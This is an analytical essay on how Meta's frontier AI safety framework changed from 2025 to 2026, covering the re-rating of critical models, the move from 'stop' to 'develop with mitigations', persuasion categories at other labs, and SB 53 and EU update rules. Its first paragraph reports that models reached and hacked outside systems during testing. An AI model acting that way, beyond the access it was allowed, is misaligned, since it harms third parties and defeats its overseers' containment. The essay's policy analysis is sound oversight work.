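In 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, as The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported. Meta promises to consider serious incidents and near misses when it looks for new outcomes, so it has reason to reconsider containment before the yearly deadline. It would still need a reliable test to set a useful threshold.

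### Re-rating a critical model

The most controversial time to revise the list is after a model has already crossed a threshold. Meta's 2025 framework provided for this. If a model reached the critical level, Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk, and look for further barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. It would add any it found to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then move down to the high level.

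Suppose the catastrophe is a long blackout, and the threat scenario is a model breaking into a power company's office network. A new model can do this, and no other tool can, so Meta rates it critical. Experts then point out that separate, better-protected computers control the power stations. Meta adds a scenario for breaking into those computers, finds that the model cannot do it, and lowers the rating to high. Meta could continue development at that level.

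The new scenario makes the list longer but the critical threshold harder to reach. Once Meta decides that breaking into the office network is not enough for a catastrophe, that scenario no longer counts. An outsider who saw only that Meta had added a scenario might think the framework had become stricter.

The case for the rule is that it makes ratings more accurate. If a catastrophe requires two steps and a model can help with only one, the model is less dangerous than Meta first thought. It would be odd to leave this out of the rating just because the experts noticed the other step late. Meta would also have paused development while it investigated and would have had to revise its framework.

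Critics could reply that the threshold moves just when a model reaches it. Catastrophes usually involve many steps, so a determined team can nearly always find another barrier. The team would also be searching while the company has an expensive model waiting, and setting a threshold in advance is supposed to guard against that pressure.

Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose Meta rates 20 models critical and half of the ratings are mistakes. Experts reconsider all 20 and judge each one correctly 80% of the time. They correct eight of the ten mistakes, but they also lower the ratings of two models that are critical. The number of errors falls from ten to four, so the ratings are more accurate. But every error before the review was a false alarm, and now two of the four errors are ratings that are too low for dangerous models.

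A fairer rule would require Meta to search as hard for dangers it had missed as for extra barriers. The experts who look for barriers could also look for shortcuts and re-examine some models with lower ratings. Independent reviewers could confirm that a new barrier was real before Meta changed the rating.

There is no public sign that Meta ever used the rule, and version 2 omits it. Meta may have dropped it because the scenarios changed. In 2025, each scenario described "an essential part" of the path to a catastrophe, so there could easily be more barriers further along. In 2026, Meta tries to make its scenarios cover the whole path. An extra barrier also matters less under the new causal standard, because a model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attack requires other things.

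But Meta could still reach a similar result. It runs a new threat modelling exercise when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a scenario. It may also rewrite scenarios, and it "may choose" to re-evaluate models under the revised framework. It no longer has written steps for doing this with a critical model. It also does not have to re-evaluate older models when a revision makes the rules stricter.

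### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta also changed what it has to do when a model reaches the high or critical level.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: label | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Critical: when development may continue | When Meta has identified adequate safeguards | When safeguards are in place and Meta has confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
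| Critical: access to the model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" for the weights |
| High: label | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| High: when release is possible | Unclear | When safeguards are in place and Meta has confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High: access to the model | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" for the weights |

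At the critical level, the condition for continuing development is stricter in one way. In 2025, Meta only had to identify adequate safeguards, but now it must also put them in place and check that they work. However, another line in version 2 permits development when catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. The access rules are also less specific, since Meta no longer restricts access to a critical model to a small number of experts.

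The change at the high level may be larger. Under the 2025 rules, Meta was to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate levels, which suggests that it could then release the model. But Meta also wrote that if its evaluations indicated a high risk, "we will not release the frontier AI externally", and it mentioned no exception. According to the 2026 change log, all levels "now permit" Meta to proceed with sufficient safeguards. The word "now" suggests that Meta saw this as more than a change of label.

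The difference matters because Meta has since released four Muse models for which it could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Under a strict reading of the 2025 rules, Meta could not have released any of them if it had rated them high.

The new rule is easier to defend than the old label, and OpenAI has a similar rule for High models. A ban based on what models can do without safeguards would soon cover most of the best models, including ones that developers could offer fairly safely through their own servers. A company that expected to break such a ban would do better to replace it with a rule it could keep.

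The timing is less reassuring, because Meta announced the new framework together with the safety report for Muse Spark, the first model that needed the new rule. This doesn't prove that Meta relaxed its standard in order to release Muse Spark, but the change log gives no reason for the change, so outsiders have little evidence against that explanation.

### Persuasion and manipulation at other companies

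Capability-led frameworks have to change too. All twelve policies that METR compared include rules for updates. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, to its own that September.

OpenAI's persuasion category and DeepMind's manipulation category overlap a good deal, although persuasion includes honest argument and manipulation usually involves deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The evidence about AI cannot have changed enough in five months to explain why the companies made opposite decisions. Either OpenAI removed a serious risk too early, or DeepMind added one that other processes could have handled. The companies may also have disagreed about what a safety framework is for.

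An outcomes-led framework might have made the disagreement clearer, because the companies would have had to describe an event, such as a foreign government using AI to change the result of an election, and say whether they thought it plausible and severe enough. But OpenAI's criteria already refer to outcomes, and its reason for dropping persuasion was still unclear, so an outcomes-led framework helps only if the company publishes its reasoning.

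The two approaches also differ in how removing an entry affects testing. In a capability-led framework, a developer that drops a capability may stop testing for it, and outsiders then cannot see whether newer models are more dangerous in that respect. In an outcomes-led framework, the same capability may matter to several outcomes. If Meta listed election manipulation as an outcome and later removed it, the company would still have reason to test how well models win people's trust, because scammers also need that skill.

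### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or earlier if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it has materially weakened. Each update needs a change log explaining how and why the framework has changed.

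These rules probably explain why Meta's framework makes two slightly different promises. Its promise of a yearly review resembles the Californian rule, and its promise to update within twelve months or after a specified trigger resembles the European one. Meta seems to have borrowed from the Code, although it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it.

The Code also makes early removal harder, because signatories cannot choose their whole list themselves. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework to fit the Code, with four main categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory that removed persuasion from its own policy would therefore still have to assess manipulation. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk similarly limits what a developer can leave out.

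Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to get outside approval before it weakens its framework. The company's justification may also come too late to affect a decision. Under SB 53, a developer could apparently weaken its framework one day, release a model under the new terms the next, and explain the change to the public four weeks later. Requiring the explanation at least a month before the first release that depends on the change would give outsiders time to object.
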